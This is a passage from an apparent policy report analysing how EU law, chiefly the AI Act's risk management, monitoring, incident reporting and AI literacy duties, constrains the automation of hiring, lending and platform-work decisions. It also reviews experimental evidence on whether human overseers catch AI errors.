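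The requirement that a person decide is the hardest to automate around, because better software does not remove it. A more accurate fraud detector may lead to fewer suspensions, but a manager still has to decide each one, even if the courier does not object. A lender, by contrast, can count on most refused applicants not objecting.

Suppose a platform has 50,000 couriers and its software recommends suspending 2% of them each month. If a person spends 30 minutes deciding each case, the 1,000 decisions take 500 hours a month, or just over three full-time posts at 150 hours each. If the law required only a review on request and 10% of the suspended couriers asked for one, the reviews would take 50 hours. Keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock would take about 730 hours, more than deciding every case. If the platform grew to 200,000 couriers, the decisions would take 2,000 hours, while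 the supervisor's hours would stay the same as long as one person could still follow the system.

The platform can lawfully reduce this work by letting software gather the evidence, send warnings before problems become serious, and close alerts that turn out to be harmless, since clearing a courier does no harm. Having managers approve each recommendation in one minute would cut the 500 hours to about 17, but it would be unlawful.

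Extending the same requirement to every decision would make most platforms unworkable. If each of the 50,000 couriers makes 300 deliveries a month, the platform allocates 15 million jobs. Even if people spent only ten seconds allocating each job, the work would take nearly 42,000 hours a month, or about 280 full-time staff. The directive lets software handle ordinary allocation but requires people to make the much rarer decisions that can end a courier's income.

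## How risk management and monitoring constrain automation

The AI Act's rules on risk management and monitoring can oblige a firm to keep people involved in an automated process, although, unlike the Platform Work Directive, they don't list decisions that a person must make. Article 9 sets duties for providers, and Articles 26 and 27 set duties for deployers. For Annex III uses such as hiring and credit scoring, all three articles apply from 2 December 2027, subject to the exemption for systems already on the market. For now, the retail chain's hiring tool has to comply with the GDPR and EU law against discrimination in employment, neither of which the AI Omnibus postponed.

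### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Under Article 9, risk management continues for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Once customers are using the system, the provider also evaluates any risks that appear in the data it collects from them. It must then adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

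Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set before testing. For example, a vendor of hiring software might decide that its tool may wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants in any group. Setting the figure early prevents the vendor from choosing a threshold that its results already meet. However, the Act doesn't specify any figures, so the vendor can still choose a lenient one.

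If the tool misses the threshold, the provider must first reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Controls such as human review are for risks it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could remove a bias by retraining its model is not allowed to leave the bias for its customers' recruiters to catch. This order tends to favour automation, because people no longer need to guard against a risk that the provider has removed from the software.

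The remaining risk, called residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or how. In practice the provider makes it first, and an authority may later disagree. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written during the negotiations, called the Commission's original test unworkable and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or information, but it has no explicit cost-benefit test. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, emphasises precaution and proportionality, which can conflict here. Two vendors with the same test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether their tools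 need human review.

### How a test result becomes a staffing rule

Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants overall, but 7% of those who have taken a career break. Retraining lowers the 7% rate to 5%, which is still above the vendor's 3% limit, and the vendor's engineers find no technically feasible way to improve the tool further. In trials where recruiters check every rejection of an applicant who has taken a career break, the rate falls to 2%. The vendor concludes that the residual risk is acceptable only with this check.

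That conclusion binds every customer. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the retail chain receives 1,500 applications a week, 15% of them from people with career breaks, and the tool rejects 60% of that group, recruiters must check 135 files a week, which takes 13.5 hours at six minutes each. Even if the recruiters rarely find a mistake, the chain cannot drop the check unless it persuades the vendor to change the instructions or buys another tool.

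The instructions may also become stricter after the purchase. A vendor that finds a new problem in its customers' data may have to add a human check that the first version did not need. A firm that had dismissed all its recruiters would then have to find new ones or stop using the tool.

### What the deployer must do while the system runs

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions. Article 13 in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text requires those instructions to state the expected accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The retail chain can compare its own results with those figures. Article 26(5) doesn't say how often to monitor. A monthly check might be enough for a tool that handles ten applications a week, but would be hard to defend for one that rejects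 hundreds.

The chain must keep the logs for longer than the six-month minimum if the tool's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A firm that keeps logs for only six months and audits its systems once a year may have deleted half of the year's records before the audit. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control the logs and have to keep them itself, so the chain should secure access to them in the contract.

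The duty to suspend use is the hardest to reconcile with an unattended process. According to the European Commission's text of Article 26, it applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may lead it to present a risk. Article 79 takes the concept of presenting a risk from product safety law, where it means a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's use. An occasional wrong rejection would therefore not trigger the duty, but the duty can apply before the chain has proof of a fault.

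Article 26 does not specify when the deployer may resume use. It is also unclear whether the chain could switch off only the automatic rejections and keep the rankings, but the duty covers the use of "that system", which suggests that the chain would have to stop using all of it.

### Serious incidents

A fault also counts as a serious incident if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category is the most relevant to hiring and lending because it includes breaches of the rules against discrimination.

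A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report it to the authorities within 15 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious incident reports as an early warning system for authorities. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the draft defines "immediately" as within 24 hours for deployers. Violations of fundamental rights are reportable only if they are serious and affect many people, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

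Putting a person between the AI system and a loan applicant does not remove the duty to report a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) includes a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment among its examples of indirect links that still make an incident reportable, so a credit officer's signature on the refusal would not remove the duty.

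After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that retrains a discriminatory model without telling them first could breach this rule, even if the new model is better.

Article 73 is outside the part of the Act that the AI Omnibus postponed, so it has probably applied since 2 August 2026. But like the right to an explanation in Article 86, it will have little practical effect until the high-risk classification rules apply.

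### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do this for most Annex III uses, though not for critical infrastructure. Any deployer must do it for a system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, or that assesses risks or sets prices in life and health insurance. The lender with 20,000 applications a month must therefore carry out an assessment, but the retail chain does not need one for its hiring tool.

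Article 27 requires the lender to describe the process, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harm could result. The lender must also explain how it will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the authority of the results. Article 27 does not set a minimum level of human involvement or make the lender wait for approval. Its main effect is to put the lender's plans on record. If the lender states that officers review every refusal and later switches to reviewing a 2% sample, it must update the assessment. An authority can also compare the description with the staff rota.

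The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire that deployers must use once it is final. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027. The lender may refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for this kind of automated credit decision. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that these cross-references could let deployers reduce the assessment to data protection risks. For example, a lender could carefully document how it secures applicants' data but give little thought to whether its model disadvantages people from certain neighbourhoods.

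### Where banks can rely on existing rules

Banks and other financial institutions already have to meet EU rules on internal governance, and the AI Act lets them reuse some of that work.

| Duty | What a financial institution may do |
|---|---|
| Quality management, as a provider | Rely largely on its governance rules, but not for risk management, post-market monitoring or incident reporting |
| Monitoring, as a deployer | Rely on its governance rules |
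| Logs | Keep them with its financial services records |
| Incident reporting, as a provider | Report only fundamental rights incidents under the AI Act if equivalent EU reporting duties apply |
| Human oversight and impact assessment, as a deployer | No special treatment |

The concession on monitoring covers only the "monitoring obligation" in Article 26(5). The duties to suspend use and report incidents are in the same subparagraph but are not monitoring in the ordinary sense, so a bank would be unwise to assume that following its governance rules satisfies them. Its existing risk committee can receive the alerts, but somebody still has to be able to stop the system. A lender outside the financial governance rules cannot use these concessions.

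### Does an unattended process breach these duties?

A process that nobody attends does not necessarily breach these duties, although it could if faults would go unnoticed or the system would not be suspended. None of the duties requires a person to see a decision before it takes effect, and software can do much of the monitoring. Software could also halt the hiring tool automatically when rejections exceed a set limit, since the Act makes the firm responsible for suspending use but does not forbid it to automate that step.

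But an automatic cut-off reacts only to the faults its designers expected. Someone has to work out whether a rise in rejections comes from a defect or from a weaker group of applicants, and then inform the vendor and the authority. Article 26(2) separately requires human overseers with the authority to act. If alerts go to an unread mailbox, the firm will probably breach both paragraphs. If a trained person answers them in time, the tool may decide individual cases alone under these duties, unless the instructions require more. The firm would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

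The Act does not regulate who does the work while an AI system is suspended, but the need to cover that work may limit automation more than the monitoring does. Reading 1,500 applications a week at six minutes each takes 150 hours, or a little over four full-time recruiters. If the retail chain has kept only one recruiter, who can read about 350, the backlog will grow by roughly 1,150 applications a week. A second AI tool could take over, but it would also be high-risk and need its own oversight. The chain could also postpone hiring for a few weeks, but a lender that delayed its decisions that long would quickly lose customers.

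Even a firm that monitors its AI system perfectly needs a plan for running the process without it. Under Article 20, a vendor that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, which could leave all its customers without the tool at once. Authorities must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report.

### A hiring tool that drifts for six weeks

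Suppose 300 of the chain's 1,500 weekly applicants are over 50, and the tool normally rejects 60% of them, the same share as for everyone else. The tool keeps learning from which candidates store managers invite. Managers start to favour younger people, and the rejection rate for older applicants rises by four percentage points a week, from 64% in the first week to 84% in the sixth. Article 15 requires providers to guard against such feedback loops, but the vendor's safeguard has failed. The drift causes 12 extra rejections in the first week and 72 in the sixth, or 252 in total over the six weeks.

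| Monitoring by age group | When the drift becomes visible | Extra rejections by then |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Around the end of week 2 | 36 |
| Monthly | Week 4 or week 6 | 120 or 252 |
| None | No set time | 252 after six weeks, then 72 more each week |

Even daily monitoring does not reveal the drift at once. Only about 60 older people apply each working day, so the daily rate can easily move six points by chance. The chain would do better to check the average of the last five working days every morning and set an alert at 68%, a level chance alone would seldom produce.

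If the drift starts at the beginning of a reporting month, a monthly report reveals it after four weeks, because the month's average is 70%. If the drift starts halfway through the month, the first report shows only 63%, which a busy manager might ignore, and the next report arrives six weeks after the drift began.

Both methods work only if the chain separates the results by age. The overall rejection rate would still be below 65% in week six, and if the tool always shortlisted the same number of people, that rate would not change. Age is not sensitive data under the GDPR, but ethnicity is, so monitoring by ethnicity would trigger stricter rules.

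After the alert, an overseer should check whether the applicants' qualifications have changed. If they have not, the chain has reason to suspend the tool. It is less certain that the fault is also a serious incident after 36 extra rejections than after 252, because the draft guidance sets no number for "many people".

Suspending the tool does not help the people it has already rejected. The chain cannot tell from the rates which rejections the drift caused, so it would have to use its logs to find and reread every rejected application from an older applicant. That means 396 files and about 40 hours after two weeks, or 1,332 files and 133 hours after six. With no monitoring, the drift could cause almost 1,700 extra rejections in 26 weeks. By then, a chain that keeps its logs for only six months would be about to delete the earliest of them.

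A recruiter who approved every rejection might not notice the drift either, because each decision could look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares the groups over time.

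## What the AI literacy duty asks of firms

Most of the AI Act's duties for automated hiring and lending start in December 2027, but its AI literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to help the people who work with their AI systems understand them. The AI Omnibus replaced the article with a milder version on 27 July 2026. Neither version requires a firm to keep a person involved in a process, so the duty affects automation mainly by determining what the remaining staff need to know.

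### What changed in July 2026

Under the original article, firms had to do their best to make the people working with their systems sufficiently AI-literate, as Tiago Sérgio Cabral, a researcher at the University of Minho, explained in February 2025. The version that the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted in July 2026 requires firms only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Firms do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

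If a credit officer still misread scores after a good course, an authority applying the old wording could have asked whether the officer knew enough, although a lender that had done its best would have had a defence. Under the new wording, the authority can ask only whether the lender took suitable measures. A lender that did nothing would breach either version. One that showed everyone the same ten-minute video could also be found in breach, because firms must still consider what their people already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it.

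The AI Omnibus left the AI literacy duty with providers and deployers. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a page from Germany's network regulator, quotes the amended article, whose first paragraph still places the duty on them. The second paragraph adds a requirement for the Commission and the member states to support firms' efforts. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German provider of free courses, also said the day after the change that AI literacy remained mandatory. Reports that the Omnibus moved the duty to governments are common but mistaken, and probably stem from the original proposal, which would have done so.

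### How the duty stayed with firms

| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 4 | Firms | Take measures to ensure sufficient literacy, to their best extent |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage firms to ensure sufficient literacy |
| Council position, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage firms to ensure sufficient literacy |
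| Parliament position, March 2026 | Firms | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy |
| Article 4 since 27 July 2026 | Firms | Take measures to support the development of literacy |

The European Commission argued in its proposal that no single approach suits all firms and that the duty was a burden, particularly for smaller ones. The proposal left in place the separate training duties for deployers of high-risk systems. In January 2026 the data protection authorities EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended keeping the duty on firms and said that any new duty for governments should complement it.

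The Council of the EU sided with the Commission, but added a reminder that firms with high-risk systems have their own duties on training and competence. It adopted this position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to keep a duty on firms (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

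Parliament largely prevailed. It had also wanted the Commission to issue guidance on how to comply, but the final article requires only practical examples. The final text omits the Council's reminder, which makes no legal difference because the reminder only referred to duties elsewhere in the Act. The preamble still calls AI literacy a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", a phrase the Commission had used to justify removing the obligation.

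### Whom the duty covers

Article 4 covers employees and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on a firm's behalf. The Bundesnetzagentur includes contractors and service providers, and applies the duty to organisations of any size in any sector. If the retail chain hires an agency to run its hiring tool, it must therefore support the AI literacy of the agency's recruiters as well as its own. It does not have to train job applicants or, on the plain wording of the article, a cashier who never works with an AI system.

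The duty applies whatever the system's risk class. The Commission says that employees who use ChatGPT to translate or write advertisements, for example, should know about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning false output that looks plausible. This guidance comes from questions and answers that the Commission published in 2025 and the law firm Sidley reproduced in *AI Literacy*.

The AI literacy duty appears to cover even systems in the lowest risk level. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harm, which does not depend on any legal duty, and the preamble to the AI Omnibus describes the original article as an obligation on "all providers and deployers of AI systems". Cabral disagrees because the definition also refers to people's rights and obligations under the Act, and he argues that it cannot apply where a system gives rise to none. A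 firm that uses AI to match invoices should still assume that the duty covers the clerks who deal with the mismatches.

### Literacy and the competence of overseers

Cabral points out that someone who oversees a high-risk system needs deeper and more specialised knowledge than Article 4 requires of staff in general. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from the think tank Interface, turns this difference into three tiers. The employees in the table are illustrative examples for the retail chain.

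| Tier | Who at the retail chain | What they should know | What the chain should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A store manager who occasionally uses a chatbot | What AI is, which systems the chain uses, common risks and whom to tell about a problem | Awareness training |
| Regular users | Marketing staff who write advertisements with AI | The limits of their tools and how to check the output | Training for each system, and why it suits the role |
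| Operators and overseers of high-risk systems | Recruiters who run the CV-ranking tool | How to spot faults, drift and bias, and when to override the tool | An assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year or when the system changes |

The tiers are a proposal, not law. Article 4 does not require firms to assess anyone, so the third tier goes beyond it and better fits Article 26(2), the rule on overseers. The sentence about not guaranteeing any level of literacy limits only Article 4. From December 2027, if the chain assigns an overseer who never learned how the tool works, it cannot defend itself by showing that it offered a course. The overseer's authority to reverse a rejection has to come from the chain's management, not from a course.

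Interface also places employees who buy high-risk tools in the third tier. The Act does not require this, but it is sensible, because a buyer who misreads the provider's instructions may commit the firm to more human checking than it planned.

### What the Commission's answers recommend

The 2025 questions and answers in Sidley's copy describe a minimum programme. A firm should:

- give its people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses
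- work out whether it is a provider or a deployer
- consider the risks of its systems
- fit its measures to that analysis and to what different people already know

The Commission accepts an internal record of training and does not expect tests, certificates or an AI officer. It considers a degree in AI development normally enough if the person also understands the firm's systems and their risks. A human in the loop needs skills specific to the system in use. The Commission warns that asking staff to read the instructions may be insufficient in many cases.

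These answers predate the amendment and explain how to reach a "sufficient level", which firms no longer have to ensure. The Commission updated its own version on 27 July 2026, according to Interface, but the older one still circulates. AESIA's *Article 4*, for example, reproduces most of it with the old wording.

Much of the practical advice remains useful. The Bundesnetzagentur revised its page after the amendment and still recommends largely the same steps, without calling for a certificate or an AI officer. The warning about instructions applies less clearly now, because handing out a manual is a measure of some kind and the lender no longer has to ensure that it teaches officers enough. But if the officers are new to credit scoring and the manual assumes knowledge of statistics, the lender has hardly taken their experience into account.

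### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities supervise compliance with Article 4, as the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* confirms. Their enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording took effect, so they could never enforce the earlier, stricter wording while it was in force.

The financial penalty is uncertain. Cabral notes that the fines in Article 99 do not cover a breach of Article 4, although member states may create their own penalties. A firm with offices in several countries could therefore face a fine in one and only an order to improve its training in another. According to the Commission's 2025 answers, a penalty is more likely if poor training led to an incident.

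The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, particularly if it results in harm. It recommends that firms record the type, content and length of each literacy measure and who took part. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, so an injured person would have to sue under other law. Cabral expects claimants to struggle to prove that the lack of training caused their loss. A refused borrower, for instance, might have to show that a better-trained officer would have approved the loan.

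The GDPR may give firms a stronger reason to train staff. Cabral argues that the GDPR's accountability rules can require training for staff who use AI to process personal data, even if Article 4 does not apply. Those rules already bind the lender and the retail chain, and the AI Omnibus did not soften them.

### How many people receive training

The available figures do not show how many firms comply. *AI literacy in life sciences*, an article by the software vendor Scilife, cites a survey in eleven member states by Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. Only 15% of respondents had done any education or training to build their AI skills in the previous year. The respondents were people, not firms, and would include some whose employers had no AI systems and therefore no duty to train them.

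Employers' plans look more ambitious. Interface cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of firms planned to retrain or upskill staff to work alongside AI. The survey covered firms worldwide and doesn't show how many carried out their plans. The training may also focus on productivity, which Interface identifies as a common weakness of corporate programmes. For example, a recruiter could learn to process applications faster without learning when to distrust an AI system's ranking of candidates.

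Article 4 applies to a growing number of firms. According to Eurostat figures in the same brief, 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large enterprises the share was 55%. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, so a single European training rate would hide large differences between countries.

The Commission's repository of training practices contains more than 40 initiatives, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Organisations submitted these themselves, so they are more useful as ideas than as evidence of what firms generally do. Copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

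It is also hard to tell whether the training works. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general population. Interface therefore advises against a certificate for now, because firms might buy untested courses just to get one.

### Whether the duty limits automation

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers the people who deal with an AI system, but it does not require that there be any. A firm that replaces an invoice clerk with an AI agent has one fewer person to train, and if nobody were involved in a process, the duty would not apply to it. In practice, somebody usually configures the software or answers complaints about it, and outsourcing that work does not remove the duty. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) will separately require human overseers.

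The duty could slightly favour automation, but the effect is too small to be a sensible reason for choosing one design over the other. Suppose the lender gives each of the 13 officers who check every application eight hours of training a year, 104 hours in total. Its lighter design needs about two officers, including the time for reviews that applicants request. Even if each of them receives 24 hours of training, the total falls to 48. The lender saves 56 hours of training a year, compared with about 1,700 hours of checking a month.

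The two remaining officers need to know more than most of the 13 did, because they decide the borderline applications, answer people who contest a refusal and have to notice when the model goes wrong. An absence also matters more, so the lender should train a third person who can take over. Article 4 applies whether or not training makes officers less likely to defer to the model.

Training can also keep a firm from automating a process by accident. A manager who has learned to recognise high-risk uses can ask the legal department before telling a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants.

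## Whether human overseers catch a system's errors

Requiring people to oversee an automated process makes sense only if they improve it. They have to notice the system's errors, know better than the system, have time to check, and be willing to override it. Experiments support some of these four assumptions better than others. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 22 of the GDPR already gives firms a reason to involve people in decisions about loans and jobs.

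### Noticing errors

Automation bias can lead people into errors they would have avoided on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

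Experience makes overseers less likely to accept a system's errors, but many experienced overseers still accept them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

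People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules. A credit officer would probably notice a missing digit in a salary more often than they would notice that a model treats parental leave as unemployment.

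A better system may make its overseers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A vendor that improves its hiring tool may therefore also have to change how people oversee it.

### Knowing better than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (both figures are Hedges' g).

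The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

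Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor that covers only generative systems and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, and the gap was larger than in the 2024 analysis (g = -0.35). Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular lender's officers would perform. The researchers ran only small checks of the agents' work.

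Professionals do not always make better judgments than an AI system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. AI has improved considerably since then, so people can probably contribute less to such tasks now.

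Loan officers may still have an advantage where the file is incomplete or the case is unusual. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This supports having officers review ambiguous applications, but only weakly supports having them review all the others.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that closely resembles the situation of the retail chain and the lender. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if they chose well. The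 applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

One group decided without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

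The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the generic AI. When either AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still affected the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and those who used the fair AI showed neither tendency. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

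Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice but still adopted some of the discrimination, so an employer cannot assume that a sceptical recruiter will filter out a tool's bias.

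The experiment simplified real hiring, because speed at sums is a poor measure of suitability for most jobs, and participants in follow-up workshops questioned the researchers' choice of characteristics to show them. But HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from the University of Washington, where researchers asked people to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

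### Time, effort and the nerve to override

Time pressure may help explain poor oversight, but the evidence is unclear. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, calls the evidence on time pressure ambiguous and notes that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. The difficulty of verifying the output may matter as much as time pressure.

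In the emissions experiment, participants who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. So the lender cannot rely on extra time alone to make its officers' checks more accurate. An officer with 15 seconds per file can hardly check anything, but no experiment shows that six minutes are enough, or that ten would be better.

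The effort of overriding a system affects how often people do it. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a figure. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but their overall accuracy did not suffer because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only £0.75. A lender that asks officers for written reasons only when they depart from the score makes agreeing with it easier. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that difference.

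It is harder to test in a laboratory whether overseers dare to override a system, because nobody there risks a job. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants afterwards. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. An employer that gives recruiters the formal power to reverse a rejection should therefore tell them when it expects them to use it.

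### Explanations, training and warnings

The evidence conflicts on whether explaining an AI's output helps the people overseeing it. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but they warn that this comparison does not show that the explanations caused the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* points out that explanations can also make people more confident in a wrong recommendation. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had received an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds.

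A system's errors can mislead even trained users. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those with an error-free version. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it does not show whether they would have done worse.

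Warnings about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A lender's equivalent would be a screen that marks the scores most likely to be wrong. The method depends on the rating models not making the same mistake as the model they check.

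A firm could also choose its overseers carefully. Beck and colleagues found that attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

That advantage may not carry over to an ordinary office. The researchers scored each participant on seven figures, four of which were wrong, and half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were also wrong. A lender probably wouldn't keep a system that made errors that often, and when errors are rare, a reviewer's false alarms matter much more.

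### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those but mistakenly overturns 3% of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 10 of the system's 20 errors but overturns about 29 of the 980 correct outputs, so the total number of errors rises from 20 to about 39.

For the lender with 20,000 applications a month, checking every case would take 2,000 hours and raise the number of wrong decisions from 400 to nearly 800. These rates are assumptions, and a firm would have to measure its own. With this reviewer, checking every case reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, checking would avoid adding errors only if the reviewer overturned no more than about 1% of correct outputs.

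The design of the review can change the result without any change in the reviewer's ability.

| Review of 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Every case | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| Only the 100 least certain cases, if they contain 12 of the errors | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Every case, with a second reviewer who must agree to any change | 5 | 1 | 16 |

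The last row assumes that the second reviewer judges independently and is as accurate as the first. Two officers who read the same misleading file will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller. Only about 39 of the 1,000 cases need a second review, so this step adds little work for a firm that already reviews every case.

Review on request is likely to do better than routine checking, because applicants who contest a refusal are more likely to have been wrongly refused. If 10% of contested refusals were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 50 errors and introduce 27 for every 1,000 contested refusals. Applicants can also give the reviewer evidence that the system never had, such as proof that they paid a bill.

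Counting all errors equally can be misleading. Checking every case would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer caught did at least three times as much harm as each one they introduced. That is plausible for a check that prevents wrongful dismissals but gives a few people undeserved second chances. It is less plausible for loans, where a mistaken approval can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

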